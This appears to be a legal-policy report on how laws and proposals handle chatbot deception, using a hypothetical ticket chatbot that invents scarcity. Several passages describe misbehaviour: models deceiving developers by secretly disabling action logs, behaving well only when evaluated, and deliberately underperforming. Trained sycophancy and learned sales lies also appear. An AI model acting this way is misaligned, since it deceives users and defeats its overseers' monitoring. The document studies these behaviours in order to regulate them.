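Some newer rules on companion chatbots go beyond disclosure. Washington State's *House Bill 2225*, a 2026 law due to take effect in January 2027, requires operators to take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques when the user is a minor. Examples include excessive praise meant to create an emotional attachment and simulated distress when a child wants to end the conversation. A judge could identify a chatbot's plea not to be left alone from a transcript, without examining the operator's intent. Manipulative praise is harder to identify, because a tutor that congratulates a child on her homework may use the same words as a companion that wants to keep her online. For a learned system, a court would have to decide whether the praise is "meant" to do anything, or look at what the developer rewarded in training.

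China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covered services that imitate human personality and communication and interact with users emotionally. It proposed to ban emotional manipulation that harms users' mental health, false promises that seriously affect their behaviour, and misleading information or "emotional traps" used to induce unreasonable decisions. It also proposed that services remind users they are talking to AI, and remind them again after two hours of continuous use.

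Using a false seat count to make a customer hurry comes close to what the draft describes as misleading someone into an unreasonable decision. Unlike Article 5, that part of the draft did not require significant harm. But the draft probably would not cover an ordinary sales chatbot, because it answers questions about tickets and does not offer emotional companionship.

### Models that deceive their developers

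California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses AI models that deceive their own developers. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering them. Such incidents include cases where a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

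If a model says it has finished a routine task while secretly disabling the software that records its actions, the developer must decide whether the model said so to conceal the disabling. SB 53 therefore effectively requires a judgment about the model's purpose. But the only immediate consequence is a report, and nobody has to prove in court that the model had a guilty mind. An engineer's reasonable suspicion, supported by logs, would be enough reason to report. The weakness is that the deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that monitors its models poorly will have less to report.

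The European Commission's guidelines discuss a related case under Article 5, in which a system learns to recognise when someone is evaluating it and suspends its bad behaviour until the evaluation ends. They treat this as a deceptive technique, which the Act may prohibit if significant harm is reasonably likely. SB 53 might cover the same behaviour during an ordinary check before release, but it exempts deception during an exercise designed to provoke it.

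The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025 to help developers meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. When assessing a model's risks, signatories must consider its propensities (how it tends to behave) as well as its capabilities. The listed propensities include misalignment with human intent, a tendency to hallucinate or obscure sources of information, and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. Signatories must also try to prevent a model from deceiving its evaluators, for example by deliberately performing badly.

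A propensity is a disposition, so the code comes closer than any of the statutes to addressing a model's character rather than its past conduct. The ticket chatbot's habit would count as lawlessness, since a clerk in its position would have a duty not to lie about the seats. But the code calls for developers to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and does not guarantee any particular customer an honest answer. It lists harmful manipulation as one of these risks, but mainly where it targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's underlying duties since 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness, although developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

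### The ticket chatbot under each rule

The table applies each rule to the original facts, in which nobody at either company planned the false seat counts.

| Rule | Who is bound | Mental element | Harm threshold | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Provider and deployer | None on the Commission's reading, though precautions matter | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | No breach, because the loss is too small |
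| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Provider | None | None | Breach only if users are not told it is AI and this is not obvious |
| Texas act, section on manipulation | Developer and deployer | Intentional aim | Encouraging self-harm, harm to others or crime | No breach |
| California bot law | Person using the bot | Intent to mislead about identity, and purpose of knowingly deceiving about content | None | No breach |
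| California SB 243 | Operator of a companion chatbot | None for the disclosure duty | None for the disclosure duty | Does not apply to customer service |
| Washington HB 2225 (from January 2027) | Operator of a companion chatbot | Depends on the technique | None for the ban on these techniques | Does not apply to ordinary ticket sales |
| China's rules, as drafted | Provider of a human-like, emotionally interactive service | None stated for misleading information | Unreasonable decision | Probably does not apply |
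| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | None for the developer, but the model's deception must serve to subvert controls | Materially increased catastrophic risk | No report, because the chatbot deceived customers |
| EU code of practice | Developers who have signed it | None | Large-scale risk | At most a propensity to assess |

The result under Article 5 would change if the chatbot sold fake cancer treatment instead of concert tickets. If the same learned habit led it to tell hesitant patients that only two places remained on an expensive course, they could lose their savings and delay real care. That would very probably be significant harm, and the company could not defend itself by proving that nobody had planned the chatbot's behavior. For the ticket buyer, ordinary consumer law is more useful than any rule in the table, and claimants are already using such laws against OpenAI.

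## How are existing consumer and product laws being applied to chatbots?

In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for a partial refund. Air Canada refused, although one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

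Moffatt took Air Canada to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia, and won. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation, the kind of claim the House of Lords accepted in *Hedley Byrne*. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

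Rivers did not need to decide what the chatbot knew or intended. Air Canada gave him no information about how it worked, so the result would presumably have been the same whether the chatbot was a fixed script or a learned system.

Rivers gave less support for his finding that the airline had been careless. He relied on Air Canada's failure to explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, and he did not discuss how the chatbot was built or tested. A company with good testing records might defend itself better, as OpenAI did against Mark Walters. The decision also does not bind other courts.

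The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the price of the flights and the reduced fare, plus interest and fees. Under that measure, the ticket buyer would get nothing if her seat was worth what she paid for it, even though she would not have bought it had she known that forty were left. She would do better to return the ticket for a refund.

### An implied promise of accuracy

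Air Canada's chatbot misstated the airline's refund policy. A developer such as OpenAI sells the chatbot itself, so its customers may have been misled about the product as well as by the chatbot's answers. The FTC has brought cases over misleading claims about AI products, mostly claims that exaggerated what the product can do. Its 2025 order against DoNotPay, for example, concerned a service advertised as an AI lawyer.

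On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed to go further, in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). President Trump had ordered the statement in Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025. The order concerned state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models". According to Inside Privacy (2026), the proposal differs from the FTC's earlier work on AI, which largely dealt with claims about capabilities.

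In its proposal, the FTC starts from the three-part deception test of 1983. It argues that AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow, and that customers rely on this promise. According to a summary by the law firm Winston (Mondaq, 2026), the FTC cites data suggesting that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. By this reasoning, a company misleads its customers if it secretly trains its model to pursue some other objective. One of the FTC's examples is a model trained to alter historical facts to fit its developer's idea of correcting past injustices.

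The proposal treats hallucinations differently. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), who opposes it, quotes its statement that such errors do not "in and of themselves raise issues" under the laws the FTC enforces, because they come from the technology's limits, not from "a design decision to prioritize objectives contrary to users' reasonable expectations".

A company can also avoid liability by telling customers what its system puts ahead of accuracy, but a sentence buried in the terms of service is not enough. The more the objective would surprise a user, the more prominent the disclosure has to be. Reed Smith (2026), another law firm, notes that the company would have to repeat the disclosure.

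Under this approach, the FTC would compare what a developer trained its model to do with what it told customers. The evidence would be reward definitions, instructions to the people who rate answers, and internal messages about both, and an investigator would ask for these first in a lawsuit. Whether the model believed its answers would be irrelevant. Steptoe (2026) advises companies to consider whether their internal documents identify competing optimisation objectives and whether their public claims about accuracy match what the model is designed to optimise.

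Sayyed (2026), in a partly favourable comment on the proposal, agrees with the FTC that a company's motive is irrelevant to deception, so a developer that steers answers to protect its reputation or to comply with a law is as liable as one that does it for money. But the FTC would still have to show that the developer steered the answers. PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* points out that AI systems already give different answers to the same question and that the FTC has offered no test to separate an honest mistake from a deliberate one.

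The ticket chatbot is hard to place in either category. Its developer chose to reward sales and didn't tell customers, which looks like undisclosed steering. But nobody chose the false seat counts. The developer would call them hallucinations, though that label fits the pattern of the errors no better here than it did under the AI Act. Everyone does expect a shop's chatbot to sell things, as the developer could also argue, but few people expect it to invent the stock level.

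It is also unclear whether the proposal covers a sales objective at all. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) emphasises companies that distort answers for "undisclosed ideological objectives". *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (ZwillGen, 2026) reads the text more broadly, as covering any undisclosed objective other than accuracy. The ticket seller gains little from this uncertainty, because its express claim about its own seats is deceptive under the 1983 test whether or not anyone steered the model. The seller would certainly quote the passage on hallucinations, but a policy statement cannot change the Act on which that test is based.

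### Objections to the proposal

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposes the FTC's AI policy proposal on free-speech grounds. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write that the government may not install itself as the "arbiter of truth". A partial answer is that the FTC's theory concerns disclosure. In principle, the FTC could show that a company trained its model to favour one side of a political argument and hid this, without having to decide which side was right.

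That answer works less well for the FTC's own example about history. To show that a model distorts historical facts, the agency has to decide what the facts are. This is easy for a concert hall, where it can check the seating plan, but many historical and political questions have no comparable record. For those questions, an agency whose commissioners the president appoints would be deciding which answers count as distorted.

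Other critics think the proposal rests on a misunderstanding of how developers make models. The Massachusetts Attorney General and twenty other attorneys general argue that no model is neutral. Developers choose the training data, reward some answers over others and keep adjusting the result. They also make models refuse to help with weapons, which overrides what the user asked for without making any answer less accurate. The proposal itself acknowledges that a system balances accuracy against other aims, such as brevity. If developers steer every model in many ways, a duty to disclose steering could produce a list too long for anyone to read.

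A narrower rule would avoid some of these problems by covering only objectives that make a model assert false things. It might cover an objective that rewards sales without checking for false claims, but not one that makes a model refuse to explain how to build a bomb.

The same letter criticises the exclusion of hallucinations. Developers may become able to prevent many of these errors as the technology improves, and leaving them in would then be a design choice. A developer that chooses not to add a cheap database check cannot easily blame the limits of technology. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a think tank's comment on the proposal, argues that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer-protection issue because people now use them for financial, legal and medical guidance.

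The most technical dispute is about preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The FTC was targeting Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which originally broadly required companies to avoid outputs that might disadvantage protected groups. The agency argues that the FTC Act "impliedly preempt[s]" a state law to the extent that the state law makes a company deceive its customers. It also says that complying with such a law would be no defence, because Congress did not provide one.

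The attorneys general reply that only Congress or the courts can decide that a federal law overrides a state one, and that the FTC concedes the FTC Act does not do so expressly. TechFreedom (2026), a technology-policy group, made a similar point in March. State consumer laws remain valid unless they conflict with federal law so much that the two cannot both stand. Colorado had repealed and replaced its law in May 2026, before the FTC published its proposal.

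The FTC's own rule on disclosure weakens its case here. A company that adjusts its model to comply with Colorado law can obey both laws by telling its customers about the adjustment. The laws would conflict only if a state forbade that disclosure or required the model to deceive people in a way that no disclosure could correct.

Both commissioners who voted supported publishing the proposal, and the comment period closed on 31 July 2026. As of early September, the FTC had not finalized the proposal or said when it might do so. A final statement would describe how the agency intends to apply companies' existing legal duties, but would not create new ones.

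### The withdrawn Rytr order

The FTC's treatment of Rytr, a small company, suggests that the agency may be reluctant to pursue model outputs. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool added specific details the user had never supplied, so anyone who posted the review would probably deceive its readers. The agency obtained an order barring Rytr from offering the service.

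In July 2025, the government's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or withdraw any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC set the Rytr order aside that December. DiResta's *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation* presents this as a key example of a change in enforcement, in which the agency drops theories that may burden innovation but still pursues false claims about AI products. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* calls the result a "dual approach".

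The accuracy proposal does not fit this division neatly, because it treats a model's design as what makes a company's promise false. If the FTC followed the proposal consistently, it would have to examine training decisions in detail, including ordinary commercial decisions that make a chatbot more persuasive or more pleasant to talk to. State attorneys general have begun to examine such decisions in court.

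### What OpenAI said and what ChatGPT did

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI when its attorney general filed a complaint against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June (Florida Attorney General, 2026). On 12 June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for a coalition of 42 states, as Harvey (2026) reported in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. British Columbia sued in September.

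On 14 October 2026, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that this approach had already won $942 million from Meta. The states accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer-protection laws and creating a public nuisance, which means endangering public health and safety.

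Some of the allegations concern what OpenAI said about its product. Iowa alleges that the company portrayed ChatGPT as a tool that puts safety first while failing to protect vulnerable users, according to Qazinform's *Eight US states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*. The states also allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Florida similarly alleges that OpenAI's marketing doesn't mention that ChatGPT regularly produces false or fabricated answers (Quartz, 2026).

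These are conventional deception claims. A court can read the advertisement, decide what it conveyed to an ordinary parent and compare that with evidence about the product, much as Justice Moshinsky did with Trivago's "best price" claim.

The states also allege that ChatGPT has reinforced users' delusions, given dangerous medical advice, encouraged people to harm themselves and helped users plan violence, including mass shootings. Much of this would not be deception even if the states proved it, because a chatbot can help someone plan an attack without saying anything false. Such conduct fits better under nuisance, negligence or the ban on unfair practices. In a deception claim, it serves as evidence that the company's statements about safety were untrue.

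The attorneys general would also have to show that the behaviour was common or serious enough to make a general claim of safety misleading. A few appalling conversations among billions might not disprove a company's claim that it takes safety seriously, but they would more easily disprove a claim that a particular safeguard prevents such conversations.

### Sycophancy as a hidden feature

Both groups include allegations about sycophancy. According to the Miami Herald, Florida alleges that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to keep conversations going by agreeing with users, because longer conversations produce more data and make users more likely to subscribe. The eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust.

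Presented this way, flattery is a fact about the product that the company knew and its customers did not. A user who asks ChatGPT whether her business plan is good presumably wants an honest assessment, so she has reason to want to know if training has made the model more likely to praise the plan. The company's failure to tell her could be a misleading omission under the 1983 test, provided the information was material. A court would not have to decide whether ChatGPT meant to flatter her or whether the plan was bad.

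This closely resembles the FTC's theory of undisclosed steering, except that the hidden objective is engagement rather than ideology. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, co-signed the July letter against the FTC's proposal and sued OpenAI in October. The two positions are compatible because the letter agreed that consumers rely on what AI companies say about their models and that the law can hold the companies to those statements.

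It will be hard to prove that sycophancy was "engineered", because training on users' ratings can produce it without anyone planning it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users too much, and later said that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. A state could use this episode to show that OpenAI understood the problem from then on, while OpenAI could use it to show that it did not want a sycophantic model and had not hidden the risk.

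The states may not need to prove a plan, but evidence of one would help with penalties. Florida is also trying to hold Altman personally responsible for decisions that it alleges put growth ahead of safety. The 42-state subpoena covers records on sycophancy, advertising and how OpenAI keeps users engaged. A document showing that managers rejected a less flattering version of the chatbot because people would use it less would be about as useful to the states as Jeremiah Park's testimony was against Coscia.

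OpenAI responded to the October lawsuits by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. It said that "no system can be perfect" and that it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". No court had established any of the allegations when the eight states filed their suits, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described them as allegations on 4 December.

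The states want civil penalties and court orders that would change how ChatGPT treats young users. They also want the court to restrict OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A judge can easily order a company to correct a misleading advertisement but would find it much harder to supervise the training of future models, and a consumer-protection statute is an odd basis for doing so.

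### Published behaviour specifications

OpenAI's answer to the lawsuits is a public claim about its product. AI developers publish far more detailed claims in behaviour specifications, which are documents that state how their models are meant to behave. OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, instructs the model not to flatter users or agree with them automatically.

A developer's published behaviour specification can become a representation to which the law holds the company. The FTC has treated privacy policies this way since the late 1990s, pursuing companies that handled personal data differently from what their policies promised. It can do so even though few customers read privacy policies, and few will read a behaviour specification, because it does not have to show that a customer relied on the claim. Developers also repeat parts of these specifications in interviews and advertisements,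 which reach many more people.

The wording decides how much a claimant has to prove. Suppose the company behind the ticket chatbot had published one of these sentences:

- "Our model reports seat numbers accurately."
- "We train our model to report seat numbers accurately."
- "We want our model to be honest."

A pattern of false counts would disprove the sentence about what the model does, whatever the developer had tried to achieve. The sentence about training is a claim about the company's own conduct, and the training records would disprove it because they show a reward for sales and none for accuracy. A developer that had trained carefully for accuracy could defend that sentence even if the model sometimes failed. The sentence about what the company wants is the safest for the company, because a claimant would again have to prove a state of mind.

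A specification might also help the ticket seller, which bought the model from the developer. If the seller chose the model because of a promise about accurate seat numbers, it could try to recover what it had to pay its customers from the developer. It could also cite the promise as a reason for believing the chatbot's claims, although its own database would still contradict them.

Holding developers to their published descriptions of how a model should behave could lead them to publish less, since a company that publishes nothing has no express promise for an attorney general to enforce. An implied promise of accuracy, like the one in the FTC's proposal, would reduce this advantage because it would also apply to companies that publish nothing. Developers would then have a reason to publish a specification, if only to disclose where other goals take priority over accuracy.

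### Defective products

When a chatbot contributes to an injury, the victim may have a product liability claim against the manufacturer, regardless of what the company promised. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company intended to deceive. It is less clear whether software that produces conversation counts as a product.

Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app in which users talk to fictional characters. She sued the app's maker, and in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, refused to dismiss most of her claims. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or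 expression in the conversations. Conway was also not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech under the First Amendment.

In its order, the court assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as courts do when a defendant asks them to dismiss a case early. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. Attorneys general had already cited the order in a December 2025 letter to AI companies, which the Iowa Attorney General has published.

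Judge Conway's distinction between design and expression is easy to apply to a missing age check but hard to apply to dishonesty, because a false sentence is expression while the reward that trained the model to produce it is part of the design. A claimant would therefore do better to challenge the training than the sentence, and to propose a safer alternative, such as a reward that penalises false statements.

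Courts have been unwilling to treat false information as a defect. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia to pick mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. An American appeals court held that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021, when it held that an Austrian newspaper was not defective merely because it wrongly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes.

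The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024), which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, so a published specification could also be evidence here. They must also consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. The preamble adds that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes, so developers cannot defend themselves by arguing that nobody programmed the conduct.

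The directive also makes the case easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but countries may restrict this defence. A developer would struggle to claim that nobody could have known the possible effects of training on user approval after experiments such as those of Williams and colleagues.

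The directive would not help the ticket buyer, because it covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss. It does cover the kind of harm suffered by the patient who believed that two places remained on a fake cancer course and became sicker because she delayed real treatment. But under the preamble, information is not a product, and the company would argue that "two places remain" is information, like the advice about horseradish. She would reply that a newspaper prints the same advice for every reader, whereas this software produced the false number because she hesitated.

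## Can a duty of truthfulness be written so that compliance can be judged?

Consumer and product laws deal with a chatbot's false statements indirectly, through what a company promised or how it designed its product. A legislature could instead require the statements themselves to be true. A court could then ignore the company's intentions and any beliefs attributed to the chatbot. But someone would have to decide what is true, how many mistakes to allow and what happens when a system makes too many.

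### Negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* proposes such a duty in detail. Evans and colleagues worry mainly about lies, by which they mean falsehoods selected for the speaker's benefit. But they do not propose a ban on lies as such, because an examiner would have to find out why a system made each statement. They also reject a ban on harmful falsehoods, because tracing the harm from one sentence is slow and expensive, and some victims never learn that they were misled.

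A ban on every falsehood would be unfair, since a system can repeat good information that later turns out to be wrong. Evans and colleagues therefore propose a ban on negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The reason for the statement is irrelevant. A chatbot that gives false seat counts breaches the standard whether it does so because they sell tickets or because it is bad at reading numbers. The ban therefore covers most lies without anyone having to identify them as lies.

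The threshold at which a statement becomes "unacceptably likely" to be false varies with the subject and with how confident the statement sounds, so a claim that is probably true can still breach the standard if the system presents it as certain. Evans and colleagues would begin with lenient thresholds, tighten them as the technology improves, and make penalties rise steeply with the seriousness of the falsehood.

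### How an examiner would judge a statement

The examiner would first work out what the statement claims. Suppose the chatbot writes "Only two left!" when two seats remain in row F and thirty-eight elsewhere. Evans and colleagues would weight each possible reading by how likely a listener is to adopt it. If 80% of customers would take this to mean the whole hall and 20% row F, the statement scores 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 on a scale where 0 is plainly false and 1 is fully accurate.

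An examiner scoring accuracy can use everything known about the case, including facts that came to light later, but negligence depends on what an AI system could have worked out at the time. One way to judge negligence is to compare the statement with what similar systems would say. *Truthful AI* gives the example of a hat seller's chatbot that claims its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type. The claim is negligent if almost all other shopping chatbots would describe the hats more accurately. This method would fail if every ticket seller trained its chatbot to increase sales, because it might then be normal for chatbots to claim falsely that tickets are running out.

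The other method uses a group of benchmark AI systems, trained to predict the examiner's accuracy scores. Let g be the examiner's score for a statement, b the benchmark's score and t the minimum acceptable score. The statement is a negligent falsehood if

g < t and b < t.

The benchmark is the same for weak and strong chatbots, so a company cannot excuse false statements by using a weak one. The table applies the test to three versions of the ticket case, with invented scores and t set at 0.5. In each version, the chatbot writes that two seats remain in the hall.

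| Facts | g | b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lookup shows forty, and forty remain | 0 | 0 | Negligent falsehood |
| The lookup is out of date and shows two, but forty remain | 0 | 0.95 | Not negligent |
| The lookup shows forty, but a tour operator has just bought thirty-eight | 1 | 0 | Not a falsehood |

The result for the outdated lookup could change if the seller should have kept it current. Evans and colleagues would plausibly hold a company responsible for failing to give its system information that it reasonably should have had. The tour operator's purchase shows a gap in the standard, because a lucky guess meets the standard but would fail the FTC's requirement of a reasonable basis.

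### Checks before and after release

Evans and colleagues want certifiers to test a system before release, and adjudicators to rule on particular statements if someone complains afterwards. A certifier needs full access to the system and a way to ensure that the company releases the same version that passed. An adjudicator needs a record of what the system said and in what context. To keep costs down, software could screen most complaints, leaving thorough investigation for the few that remain uncertain. Other organisations could act like mystery shoppers, trying to get released systems to say false things and publishing the results.

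This is stricter than the rules people face. People are generally free to tell white lies or repeat unchecked rumours, and few would accept having everything they said recorded in case somebody wanted to challenge it. Evans and colleagues give reasons for treating AI systems differently. A company can record its chatbot's statements fairly cheaply and automate much of the checking. It may eventually be able to build a system that cannot lie even when its owner tells it to. People also have interests in privacy and free speech that a chatbot does not, at least for now.

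They also argue that the usual restraints on lying are weaker for software. A chatbot has no friendships to lose by lying, and a company that automates its lies does not depend on staff who might refuse to take part or might tell a journalist.

### Careless speech

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, are less concerned with outright lies than with small errors in answers that sound authoritative. They call such answers careless speech. The term covers a response to a factual question that a chatbot presents as correct or objective, if the response has at least one of these defects:

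- false or invented facts
- sources that represent only one viewpoint
- missing context
- no indication of uncertainty
- references that are missing, irrelevant or wrongly summarised

A single careless answer may do little harm, but the damage builds up as people repeat the errors and developers train new models on them. Wachter and colleagues give the example of the Scots-language Wikipedia. An American teenager who did not speak Scots wrote much of it by replacing English words one at a time using a dictionary. Few people read the articles closely enough to object. When Wachter and colleagues asked ChatGPT to answer in Scots, it too treated the language as English with an accent.

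They find no general duty in EU law requiring a chatbot to tell the truth. The most promising precedent is a German case about Google's autocomplete function, which suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when users typed a businessman's name. The suggestions reflected what other people had searched for, but the Federal Court of Justice held that users would expect a real connection between the words and the man. Google did not have to check suggestions in advance, but once it knew that one was false, it had to act and prevent similar cases. The businessman won because the suggestions damaged his reputation, so the decision may not help someone who receives a wrong answer about history.

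Wachter and colleagues propose a new legal duty to minimise careless speech. AI companies would have to align their models with reliable evidence, draw on diverse and representative sources, and report openly on how they did so. On contentious subjects they would have to consult the people affected. No single company or public body would decide what is true.

The duty covers omissions, which Evans and colleagues leave out, but it is harder to enforce. A regulator can check whether a company consulted people and published a report, but would struggle to judge whether an answer about philosophy drew on enough traditions. The word "minimise" does not establish when a company has done enough. The false seat count might not qualify as careless speech, because the hesitant customer never asked a factual question. Wachter and colleagues also do not specify what she could claim if it did qualify.

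### Truthfulness and credibility

An adjudicator can only compare a statement with what it has good reason to believe. A developer who wants to meet a truthfulness standard will therefore train its model to make statements that the adjudicator finds credible. These statements are usually true, but if the adjudicator is wrong about something, training will favour the same mistake, and customers may trust the mistaken answer more because the system is certified.

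The ticket seller could exploit this without changing its chatbot by releasing seats to its database two at a time and keeping the rest in a separate file. The chatbot's statement that "two seats remain" would then always match the record that the adjudicator consults, even if most seats were unsold.

Evans and colleagues accept that every way of judging truth will produce errors. They propose letting companies present evidence, publishing the reasons for decisions and keeping many rulings provisional. Later rulings would depend on evidence rather than precedent. An adjudicator could reverse a penalty if a supposed falsehood turned out to be true, though these measures help only if somebody eventually discovers the mistake.

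Correcting mistakes becomes harder if AI systems understand a subject better than the people judging them. Adjudicators must then either punish claims they cannot check, and lose the system's knowledge, or accept those claims and leave the system free to lie. Evans and colleagues suggest using trusted AI systems to check others, or certifying the training method instead of the answers. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether a model trained to tell the truth on questions people can check would also do so on questions they cannot.

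### Misleading without a false statement

"Only two seats left in row F" is true and has just one plausible literal meaning, so the weighting method that catches "Only two left!" does not catch it. The method also doesn't catch complimenting a customer's ear for music or not mentioning the other thirty-eight seats.

Evans and colleagues deliberately exclude such cases. They would like AI systems to avoid misleading people in any way, but consider that goal too vague for a standard that companies and examiners have to apply. The risk is that a model trained to sell will rely more on the misleading tactics the standard still permits. If customers notice false seat counts more easily than flattery or selective truths, a ban on false counts could leave them worse protected, especially if a certificate has made them less careful.

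The proposal's main answer is to let users ask follow-up questions, a technique called truthfulness amplification. The customer could ask, "Would an independent auditor say that you have misled me in this conversation?" If auditors have published enough decisions to make the right answer clear, a chatbot that had misled her would have to admit it, decline to answer, which should make her suspicious, or tell a negligent falsehood.

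This would work well for a careful buyer with time to spare, but false scarcity is meant to rush people. A chatbot with enough data on its customers might also identify those who never ask such questions. Certifiers could reduce the problem by asking the questions themselves. Evans and colleagues suggest an automated search for conversations in which a system says something false and then defends it when questioned. But certifiers can check only for the kinds of misleading conduct they think to ask about.

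Cautious language creates another loophole. Evans and colleagues would let a system express almost any opinion with enough doubt, even that the Earth is flat, if it adds that nearly every scientist disagrees. This protects unpopular ideas that might turn out to be right. But if the chatbot writes, "I'm not certain, but seats may be running out," a customer who knows the chatbot can look up the number will probably take the hint seriously. A rule can close this loophole for seat counts by requiring the chatbot to give the number.

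### Political control

A body that decides what AI systems may present as true would be an attractive target for any government. Evans and colleagues mention the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and describe a less dramatic failure, in which politicians appoint sympathetic judges, those judges make biased rulings, and later judges or AI evaluators treat the rulings as established fact.

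One protection is the freedom to express doubtful opinions with a caveat. Evans and colleagues would treat any ban on properly qualified opinions as a warning sign. They also favour several evaluation bodies, or a decentralised one modelled on Wikipedia or on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. They concede that more bodies would also give political groups more chances to capture one. Their proposal would not directly restrict what people say, but that becomes less reassuring as more people get their information from chatbots.

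### "Truth-seeking" models in government contracts

The US government has tried to require truthfulness by contract. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed in July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models developed according to two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models "shall be truthful" when users ask for facts or analysis, and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

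The order has a political target, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it presents as an ideology that displaces the commitment to truth. One of its examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. An agency can check such pictures against the historical record. But the order also objects to models incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and people disagree about what those concepts explain. Another president could keep the term "truth-seeking" and list the opposite ideas as suspect.

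The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) implemented the order that December with a memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memo requires only that vendors explain how they built, trained and modified their models, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. It does not bar agencies from buying any particular model. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reports that agencies must request at least four sets of information, including the vendor's acceptable use policy. An article in Lawfare criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate their own performance and for lacking controls on the outcome.

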